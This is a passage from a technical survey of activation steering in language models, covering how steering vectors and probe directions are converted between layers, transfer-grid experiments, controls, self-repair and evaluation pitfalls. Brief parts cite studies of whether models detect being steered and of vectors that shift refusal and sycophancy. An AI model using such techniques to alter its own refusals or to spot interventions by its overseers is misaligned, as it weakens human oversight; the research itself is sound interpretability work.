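| Jacobian on one prompt | two forward passes to convert a steering vector, or one forward and one backward pass for a probe | may not hold on other prompts or for strong vectors |
| Averaged Jacobian | the same passes on each of ten to 1,000 prompts | effects that vary between prompts cancel |

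The compute given for the two Jacobian methods is for multiplying one vector by J or Jᵀ, which doesn't require the whole matrix. To estimate Jv, one adds εv to the hidden state at layer l, with ε small, then subtracts the plain run's hidden state at layer m from the modified run's and divides by ε. Computing the full matrix, as the J-lens requires, takes far more compute. Solving for an earlier steering vector takes an intermediate amount, because iterative solvers need many products with J and Jᵀ.

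**Regression** finds the matrix A and constant vector p that best predict h(m) as Ah(l) + p. It suits probes well because Aᵀw gives the best linear prediction, from layer l, of the old probe's score at layer m. It requires no labels.

Regression is riskier for steering vectors. Suppose a coordinate at layer m equals x + z, where x comes from the same position at layer l and z comes from another token through attention. If x and z both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, regressing the coordinate on x gives a slope of 1.8. But adding 1 to x raises the coordinate by only 1, because z stays the same. The Jacobian gives the correct slope of 1. Yan and colleagues prove that regression and the averaged Jacobian can agree, but their proof doesn't cover this case because they treat the later state as a function of one earlier state, and here it also depends on another token.

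Most of the evidence for steering with regression maps comes from moving vectors between models. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted a map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B at similar relative depths, using ten million tokens for the base models. On most of their multiple-choice tasks, converted vectors changed the larger model's answers much as its own vectors did. Bello, Das and colleagues note that another group got mixed or negative results with similar maps.

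The formula Av + p for the converted vector should not include the constant p. A steering vector is a difference between two hidden states, so p cancels: (Ah₁ + p) − (Ah₂ + p) = A(h₁ − h₂). Adding p shifts every converted vector in the same direction, regardless of the concept it represents.

Injecting vectors and recording their effects at a later layer avoids the problem of correlation. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) uses this method to fit linear maps from disturbances at a middle layer to their effects at the last layer. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, fits a matrix and a constant to 140 concept vectors and the changes they caused at layer 41. For concepts left out of the fit, the predicted change had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real one. The injected vector, rescaled but not otherwise converted, gave 0.44, and predicting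 the same change for every concept gave 0.31.

But 140 pairs can't determine a matrix with thousands of rows and columns. The usual least-squares solution ignores any part of a new vector that lies outside the span of the 140 training vectors. The map may also partly predict something specific to this setting, the model's report that it has detected steering. For the concept of anger, the change that arrived promoted "Yes" and "detect" and suppressed tokens for anger itself.

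**Rotation.** A rotation is the safest map to invert because its inverse never changes a vector's length, but using one may make some directions more accurate and others less. In the example, the rotation closest to J turns (0, 1) into (0.55, 0.83), which has a cosine of 0.87 with the vector that arrives, compared with 0.45 for the unchanged vector. But it also turns (1, 0) into (0.83, −0.55), although (1, 0) arrives unchanged.

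*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses rotations to map lens vectors from one model to another. It fits each rotation on one set of concepts and tests it on concepts that share no word stems with that set. Its controls include a random direction, the receiving model's own vector, a best linear map and a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs. Anyone adapting this design to two layers of one model should also test the unchanged vector as a control, which wasn't possible between models of different widths.

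The Jacobian on a single prompt is exact for very small changes to that prompt. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) computes a related but different matrix, which he calls the detached Jacobian, by freezing the nonlinear parts of a model, such as the attention weights and normalisation factors, at their values for one prompt. The detached Jacobian reproduces the model's final hidden state for that prompt with an error of about one part in a million.

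That accuracy doesn't make the matrix suitable for converting steering vectors. For example, if we freeze one factor of f(x) = x·x at 3, the frozen version gives the correct output, 9, at x = 3. But raising x from 3 to 3.1 increases the true output by 0.61. The derivative at 3, which is 6, predicts an increase of 0.6, while the frozen version predicts only 0.3. Golden also finds that the matrix doesn't work even for nearby inputs and must be recomputed for every prompt.

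For a steering vector that has to work on many prompts, a Jacobian averaged over prompts is more suitable than one from a single prompt, but averaging can remove most of the map between layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) measured this in Ouro, a language model that runs the same layers several times. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, single-prompt Jacobians near the target layer had sizes of about 1.3 to 1.5. The averaged Jacobian was almost as large one block from the target (1.24), but more than one loop away it shrank to between 0.13 and 0.3 and kept only a few directions.

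If the average J is small, a converted vector will be too short, and a vector solved for at an earlier layer will be too long. Comparing Jv across a handful of prompts before averaging is a quick check. If the results point in very different directions, no single converted vector will suit all the prompts.

### Moving concepts between layers

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, a preprint that nobody has yet replicated, convert hidden states without solving for an exact match. They let a model reason in several cycles without writing its thoughts down. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, each cycle works as follows:

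1. Take the hidden states at layer 28 of eight placeholder positions after the prompt.
2. Write each one approximately as a sum of layer 28's lens vectors, with coefficients that are positive or zero.
3. Keep the coefficients, but multiply them by layer 12's lens vectors for the same words.
4. Add the result to the placeholders' hidden states at layer 12 and run layers 13 to 28 again.

So if layer 28 contains 3 units of "seven", layer 12 receives 3 units of its own vector for "seven". The conversion preserves the labels, but it doesn't guarantee that the same vector arrives at layer 28. Lens vectors are probe weights, and using them as steering vectors has the side effect described above. In the two-coordinate example, one unit of the first "word" at layer m, (1, 0), is converted to (0.71, 0.71) at layer l and arrives at layer m as (1.41, 0.35).

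Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the error. The bound depends on how accurately the coefficients can be recovered after they are written into a layer, and on the largest singular value of the target layer's dictionary. For a dictionary of 100,000 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, that value is at least 4.9, so the bound can allow a large error in the result even when the errors in the coefficients are small.

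On eight reasoning and coding benchmarks, the version without extra training averaged 47.9%, compared with 47.5% for the best competing method that reasons in hidden states, a difference too small to mean much given the variation between runs. A version that trained the placeholders and the strength of the added vectors reached 50.2%. Replacing the lens-vector conversion with a trained one lowered accuracy on four benchmarks from 53.9% to 51.5%, so fixed lens vectors can do better than a learned map, at least with this amount of training.

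Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, convert directions for concepts such as "black hole", which have no unembedding row because they take more than one token. Their method, Concept Lens, puts the concept into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The hidden states on that unrelated sentence, minus their usual values, give a vector v_c for the concept at layer c. To move it to another layer s, they multiply v_c by the averaged Jacobian from layer c to the end of the model, then use ridge regression to find the vector v at layer s with nearly the same effect:

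J_s v ≈ J_c v_c

The conversion works from an earlier layer to a later one or the reverse, because both layers have a map to the same final layer. But it can only preserve effects that appear in the final layer on average, and ridge regression weakens the effects that J_s shrinks.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 questions with an unstated middle step, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. With the J-lens, the middle concept ranked in the top ten at some layer in a preselected middle range in 36.6% of cases. Another lens, the R-lens, succeeded in 54.5% of cases, and an earlier method with a fixed list of concepts succeeded in 21.7%. Most failures happened because the method never proposed the right concept. When they added it to the list of candidates by hand, it ranked in the top ten in 80 to 99% of cases.

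These scores are weak evidence about the conversion itself. To score a concept, Gong and colleagues compare J_s v with the hidden state after applying the same lens to it. But J_s v is a filtered copy of J_c v_c, which they had before converting. The conversion matters more when they edit the model at layer s. They report that swapping one converted concept for another moved the model's answers towards the new concept, which is better evidence that the vectors work at that layer.

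### The side effects of steering with a probe's weights

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of treating a probe direction as a steering vector. They start with a probe w on the final hidden state, such as one for past tense, and convert it to q = Jᵀw at the layer where they steer. They then look for the vector u that raises the probe's score by a set amount while changing the model's predictions as little as possible, and add u instead of q.

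For small u, the change in the predicted probabilities is about ½uᵀGu, where

G = JᵀHJ

KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, measures how much the next-token probabilities change. The matrix H describes how sensitive those probabilities are to each direction in the final hidden state. Minimising the divergence while holding q·u fixed gives a vector proportional to G⁻¹q. If the predictions were equally sensitive to every direction, H would be the identity and G⁻¹q would equal J⁻¹w, the exact solution for a steering vector. In the two-coordinate example, multiplying by G⁻¹ turns (1, 1) back into (1, 0).

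In practice, G is nearly impossible to invert directly. In GPT-2 Small, its largest singular value was around ten million times its smallest. Wang and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity to G before inverting it, as in ridge regression. They recompute the direction for every prompt and take several steps towards the target. For models with 8 billion parameters, they use an approximation that needs a few hundred partial forward passes per case.

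The tests covered three verb forms in early and middle layers, plus late layers in GPT-2 Small. The table shows how many times larger the unintended change in predictions was with other methods when they changed the verb form by the same amount.

| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure, but adding q | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
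| Best of five older methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The figures are medians and include only cases where both methods reached the target. The first row is the fairest comparison, because both versions adapt to each prompt and differ only in how they use the probe direction. FishBack had the smaller side effect in 70 to 87% of those cases. At a relative depth of about 0.75 in the two larger models, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, and G was also easier to invert there. This fits the finding that late layers mostly copy small changes. The tests used verb forms, which affect the next token directly, and don't cover broader behaviours such as sycophancy.

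In *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) train a concept space shared by several layers, which avoids converting directions between pairs of layers. They normalise the hidden state h from any of the chosen layers and multiply it by the same matrix R, which reduces it to fewer coordinates. They then apply a scale and shift specific to that layer, and a single small network f turns the result into a score for the concept. The steering direction at a layer is the gradient of that score with respect to h, so it depends on the prompt.

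The layer-specific scales let one scoring network handle a concept that changes direction. In the toy model where "plural" moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the scales can set the second coordinate to zero before layer 11 and the first coordinate to zero after it. The score can then be the sum of the two scaled coordinates.

In multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours, steering several layers this way gave the intended answer 87.2% of the time in Llama 2 7B and 85.1% in Qwen3 14B. Adding CAA vectors at several layers gave 64.3% and 66.8%, and the best other method gave 74.2% and 69.6%. Li and colleagues' method differs from CAA in several ways, including its use of a trained network and directions that adapt to each prompt, so the gain may not come from the shared space. The gradient is also a kind of probe direction, which shows how to raise the score at that layer but not how later layers will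 respond.

### Finding directions with the largest effect

The Jacobian can also supply steering vectors without a vector to convert. Power steering looks for the vector of length 1 at a source layer that causes the largest change at a target layer. This is the first right singular vector of J, and repeated multiplication finds it:

1. Start with a random vector v.
2. Compute Jᵀ(Jv) and scale the result to length 1.
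3. Repeat until v stops changing.

Each round strengthens the directions that J stretches most. In the two-coordinate example, the first round turns (0, 1) into a vector along (1, 1.25), and the second gives one along (1, 1.14). The final direction is (1, 1.13), and J makes vectors along it 1.46 times as long. To find several directions, one runs the procedure on several vectors and keeps them at right angles to each other.

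An older method, MELBO, also searches for a vector with a large effect on a later layer, but optimises it directly at a realistic strength. This accounts for the model's nonlinear response but takes more computation. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, estimate that power steering takes about 15 forward passes per pair of layers. They compared it with MELBO and CAA on seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour in Qwen3-14B. Power steering did about as well as MELBO when they measured the probabilities of the answers, and slightly worse when they judged written text. Both steered more strongly than CAA.

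The clearest result comes from arithmetic in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Given a few examples with bare answers, the model answers problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" without showing any steps, and is right about 6% of the time. A vector added at layer 7, found by searching for large effects at layer 25, made it work step by step and raised accuracy to 90%. The model could already multiply such numbers correctly 97.5% of the time, so the vector changed its approach to the problem rather than giving it a new ability.

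This vector was the best from a search over 378 pairs of layers, which probably inflates the 90%. But it raised accuracy from 7.5% to 80% in a later test on similar problems. On harder word problems, which the model could already mostly solve, the vector lowered accuracy from 79% to 68% at the same strength.

The directions with the largest effect on a later layer depend much more on the source layer than on the target layer. In one case in Qwen3-8B, the strongest direction at layer 14 for target layer 19 had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the strongest one for target layer 27. The Jacobian from layer 14 to 27 is the product of the Jacobians from 14 to 19 and from 19 to 27, so if the 14-to-19 Jacobian stretches one direction far more than the others, that direction will usually have the largest effect on layer 27 too.

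Directions from different source layers, by contrast, did not lie in a common subspace, even when they had similar effects on behaviour. This is expected from the conversion rules, because a vector added at layer 7 has changed by the time it reaches layer 14. A test of whether the two layers' directions are related should first carry the earlier vector forward with Jv, then compare the result with the later vector.

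### Comparisons with the unchanged vector

Of these studies, only *Steering Awareness* compares a converted vector directly with the unchanged one. Wu and colleagues compare their conversion with a trained map, Wang and colleagues compare theirs with the raw probe direction q, and Bello and colleagues compare theirs with native vectors in the receiving model. Wu and colleagues come close to a direct comparison in a test on finding paths through a graph, where passing on the whole hidden state gave 84.0% accuracy and the lens-vector version gave 88.8%. But the whole state contains much more than the selected words, so the difference may come from the selection rather than the conversion.

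The comparison in *Steering Awareness* measures similarity to the change that arrives at a later layer, not how well the model is steered. The unchanged vector had a cosine of 0.44 with that change, but it could still steer well from the later layer. The reasoning vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* worked about equally well at most layers despite a similar mismatch.

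## Testing whether a transferred intervention works

Two vectors can point in different directions and still steer equally well, so cosine similarity can't establish whether an intervention transfers. A test of transfer should compare the effects of steering with the transferred vector and the native vector at the same layer, and include random vectors of the same length as controls.

### The transfer grid

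In a transfer grid, each row is the layer a vector comes from and each column is the layer where someone adds it. The diagonal contains the native vectors, and all the other cells contain transferred ones. To fill it in:

1. Split the prompts as for a layer sweep, and keep some topics and some rewordings for the final test only.
2. Extract a vector at each of, say, eight layers spread over the model's depth.
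3. Rescale every vector to the same relative strength at the layer where it goes in, and test several doses, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the typical hidden-state length.
4. For every cell and dose, measure how often the target behaviour occurs and how much accuracy the model loses on an unrelated test.
5. At every layer, repeat this with no vector, with random directions and with vectors built from shuffled labels.

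Testing every pairing of eight source layers with eight target layers at four doses gives 256 settings, before controls. A converted vector is tested as an additional condition alongside the unchanged one.

Comparing vectors at only one steering strength can be misleading. At a high strength, the native vector might produce the behaviour in 97% of outputs and the transferred one in 95%, even though the gap is larger at a lower strength. Vectors also differ in the strength they need. When McKenzie and colleagues steered with the same strength for every direction, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in at most 2.7% of responses, compared with 7.4% when they set the strength for each direction separately. The uniform strength was too high for some directions and too low for others. It therefore makes sense to compare vectors at equal strengths and also at the highest strength that keeps each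 vector's loss of accuracy within a fixed limit.

### Working out one cell

Suppose the target behaviour occurs in 20% of outputs without steering, 60% with the native vector, 45% with the transferred vector and 22% with a random one. The transfer ratio is

(transferred − unsteered) / (native − unsteered) = (45 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 25/40 = 0.63

For the random vector, the ratio is 2/40, or 0.05. The transferred vector therefore has a bit under two thirds of the native vector's effect, far more than the random vector has.

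With 200 prompts per condition and independent errors, the standard error of this ratio is about 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.83. Using the same prompts in every condition usually narrows the interval. A bootstrap accounts for the shared prompts by drawing prompts at random with replacement, recomputing both the numerator and denominator of the ratio, and repeating this a few thousand times.

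The ratio means little when the native vector has almost no effect. If the native vector raises the rate of the behaviour from 20% to 23% and the transferred one raises it to 26%, the ratio is 2, but both effects could be noise. The raw percentages should always appear next to the ratio.

Both halves of the grid are worth filling in, because transfer can work much better in one direction than the other. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* measured transfer between models with the same kind of ratio. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but transfer in the reverse direction gave only 28%. One transfer between two Qwen2.5 models had a ratio of −0.34, so the vectors made the receiving model worse.

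### Controls that are strong enough

A random direction is a weak control because hidden states hardly vary along most random directions. A shuffled-label vector is a stronger control. It comes from the same examples as the real vector, but with the labels swapped in half of the pairs. The differences then mostly cancel, so the vector needs rescaling. Exactly half the pairs should be swapped, because swapping 55 of 100 leaves a tenth of the real vector with its sign reversed, and rescaling magnifies it.

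A vector for a different behaviour is an even stronger control. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave models ten worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then steered with a function vector, which sums the average outputs of a few attention heads that carry information about the task. In the table, a score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 is the gain from replacing the last token's hidden state with the one from a prompt with correct answers, at the steering layer and every layer after it.

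| What they added at one layer | Qwen2.5 7B, present to past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Another task's vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| The task's own vector, scaled to the natural difference between prompts | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In Llama, only the correct task's vector worked. In Qwen, the wrong task's vector worked at least as well, and a comparison with the random direction alone would not have shown this. The random direction also had a clear negative effect in Llama, so testing one random direction isn't enough. Testing ten or more shows how much results vary by chance.

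### Shared code or mere persistence?

If a layer-13 vector v also steers the model when added after layer 8, either layers 9 to 13 respond to it or the skip connections carry it past them. We can tell which by adding v after layer 8 and subtracting it after layer 13, while keeping everything the layers in between wrote. The share of the effect that survives is the effect with the subtraction divided by the effect without it.

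In the toy model, layer 11 responds to (1, 0) by adding (−1, 1), and later layers read "plural" along (0, 1).

| Added before layer 11 | Change after layer 11 | Change after subtracting the added vector | Still "plural" along (0, 1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | yes |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | no |

Both vectors steer the model equally well and produce the same change downstream, so only the subtraction distinguishes them. The first vector uses an encoding that layer 11 responds to, while the second is only carried forward.

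The test needs to compare the transferred vector with the native layer-8 vector. If the native vector's effect survives subtracting that vector after layer 13, but the transferred vector's effect doesn't survive the same procedure, the transferred vector's effect depended on persistence. If both effects survive to a similar degree, that supports a shared code, although layers 9 to 13 could also respond to the two vectors in different ways. Persistence can't explain success when a vector is moved to a later layer. In that case, subtracting v just before the unembedding shows how much of the effect comes from v acting directly on the output.

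Shih and colleagues ran this test with 14 function vectors in the same two models. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless they subtracted it late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. By those depths, comparison vectors also affected the answer, so the researchers found no sign that the model had converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task.

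These function vectors were in effect transferred between layers. If the paper labels heads with the layer first, as is usual, the Qwen vector in the table came from heads in layers 16 to 18 and was inserted at layer 7, and the Llama vector came from layer 13 and was inserted at layer 8. The persistence result is what we would expect if the skip connections carried each vector up to the layers that normally use those heads' output.

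Subtracting all of v can overshoot. If the layers in between have already removed 30% of v, the subtraction leaves −0.3v, which may steer the model the opposite way and make a surviving effect look smaller. A surviving share below zero may be a sign of this. The alternative is to measure how much of v is left by comparing the steered and unsteered hidden states, and subtract only that amount. The comparison requires the same text in both runs, so it works for the prompt and the first answer token but not once the answers diverge.

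If the model treats v as the concept, the same edit should have different consequences when the question changes. A surviving effect alone doesn't show this. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one, then edited its hidden representation to flip one part of that state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly. A function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases in the first version, but its cosine similarity with the successful edit was only about 0.25. So two interventions can have comparable success rates while changing the hidden representation in very different ways.

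### Self-repair

A good vector can still look ineffective if later layers undo part of the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this by removing attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model:

1. Run a prompt that calls for a fact. For every attention and MLP output, multiply by the unembedding to find how much it adds directly to the score of the model's top token.
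2. Run the prompt again, but replace one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt.
3. Measure the direct contributions of the later layers again, along with the drop in the final score.

The drop was usually smaller than the lost contribution, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it, which should make the drop larger. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss.

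Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a token's score and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the attention layer also removes the MLP's response, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though the MLP hasn't repaired anything in the ordinary sense.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) repeated the measurement for single attention heads on ordinary text, across several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that was lost.

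Part of the compensation for removing a head comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the last hidden state, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up the remaining contributions. If a token's score is 10, the head added 0.5 and the rescaling factor rises by 2%, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no later layer has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they count negative values as zero, which raises the average.

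Self-repair makes interventions at earlier layers look weaker than they are compared with those at later layers. Suppose a middle layer adds 2 to the right token's score, and later layers restore 70% of the loss when it is removed. Removing it then lowers the score by 0.6. Removing the last layer, which adds 1, lowers the score by 1 because no later layer can compensate. The evidence for self-repair is best for middle layers. McGrath and colleagues found that the first layers add almost nothing directly to the top token's score, so comparing a layer's direct contribution with the effect of removing it can't measure how much the model restores for those layers.

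Unlike steering, which adds something, these experiments remove something. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that nobody has yet replicated, comes closer to steering. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer's addition points partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both additions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

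When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added some of it back. The next layer fully reversed some directions and reinforced others, so it can affect two vectors of equal length very differently. Its opposition began to weaken once the contribution exceeded about twice its normal size. The researchers suggest this may be why steering often needs large vectors, but they didn't test this on steering vectors.

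One way to look for such corrections in a steering run is to subtract the unsteered hidden state from the steered one after each later layer and measure how much of v is left. A fall from 100% to 40% within a few layers means those layers have cancelled most of it. They may also have converted it, as layer 11 does with (1, 0), so a probe for the concept at the later layer should show whether the concept itself has weakened. For an ablation, the equivalent test is to hold the later layers' outputs at their original values and see whether the score drops more.

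The transfer ratio avoids some of this problem because the native and transferred vectors in a column pass through the same later layers. Self-repair therefore distorts comparisons between columns more than comparisons within a column.

A model can also recover in the text it writes, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it restarted its answers. Much of this recovery is a reaction to the text already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. A score for the whole answer can therefore understate the vector's initial effect, which scoring the opening separately shows.

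### Hidden states outside their normal range

A large enough vector can put the model in a state that no text would produce. The function vectors in the table were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the hidden states for correct and shuffled prompts at that layer in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that difference, they had almost no effect. Replacing the hidden state at that one layer with the one from the correct prompt also had almost no effect.

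The comparison may exaggerate how unnatural the vectors were. They were injected before the layers whose heads supply the task information, so the two prompts' representations may hardly differ at that point. Comparing each vector with the natural difference at the layer it came from would be fairer.

Signs of this problem are that the behaviour changes only at doses far above the natural difference, that unrelated vectors of the same length also change it, and that accuracy on other tasks falls at the same dose. Ablations can have the same problem. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing a head's output with zeros can considerably change the length of the hidden state, and they suggest avoiding it. The head's outputs on other text are a safer replacement.

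### Noise that looks like rotation

If the vectors from two layers have a low cosine similarity, the direction may have turned, or one of the estimates may be poor. It helps to compare vectors from two halves of the data at the same layer, and to build both layers' vectors from the same prompts and token position. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt in Llama 2 7B. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. A difference in prompts can therefore look like a rotation between layers. In the grid, a low cosine with a transfer ratio near 1 suggests a false rotation, though vectors that really differ can also have similar effects. If noise caused the low cosine, more examples should raise it.

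### Layers chosen after the results are in

The best of the 56 transferred cells in an eight-by-eight grid usually looks better than it is, as does the best layer in a probe sweep. A cell that scored high by luck tends to have much lower ratios at neighbouring layers, and its ratio falls on new prompts. Shih and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the task, layer and strength on separate data before running their main comparison.

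The choice of layer can also depend on how the examples are worded. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) used LayerNavigator to choose a layer, then chose again after altering the examples with programs that swap synonyms or introduce typos. The chosen layer moved by up to 17 positions. These programs search for changes that do damage, so ordinary rewording probably matters less, but a transfer result that holds only for the original wording can't be generalized beyond those prompts.

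### Multiple choice and free text

A vector can raise the probability of the answer "A" without changing what the model writes. Raj's sycophancy vector shifted written answers as intended, but the refusal vector did not. Subtracting it lowered the refusal rating from 2.62 to 2.25, and adding it also lowered the rating, to 2.51. When adding and subtracting a vector move the rating in the same direction, the vector is probably disrupting the text in general rather than controlling the intended behavior.

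Ratings by another language model can hide this disturbance. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge may count as hallucination. This may be why both adding and subtracting Raj's hallucination vector raised the hallucination rating. Rating coherence separately helps to catch the nonsense, as does counting answers that never end. Raj had to drop 12 of 288 sets of answers because of such endless answers, all from Llama 3.1. Dropping them without reporting it makes strong steering look better than it is.

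Some multiple-choice results do carry over to free text. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), difference-in-means vectors did best on most datasets in both formats. Multiple choice may therefore be good enough to narrow down the grid, leaving free-text tests for the cells that a transfer claim depends on.
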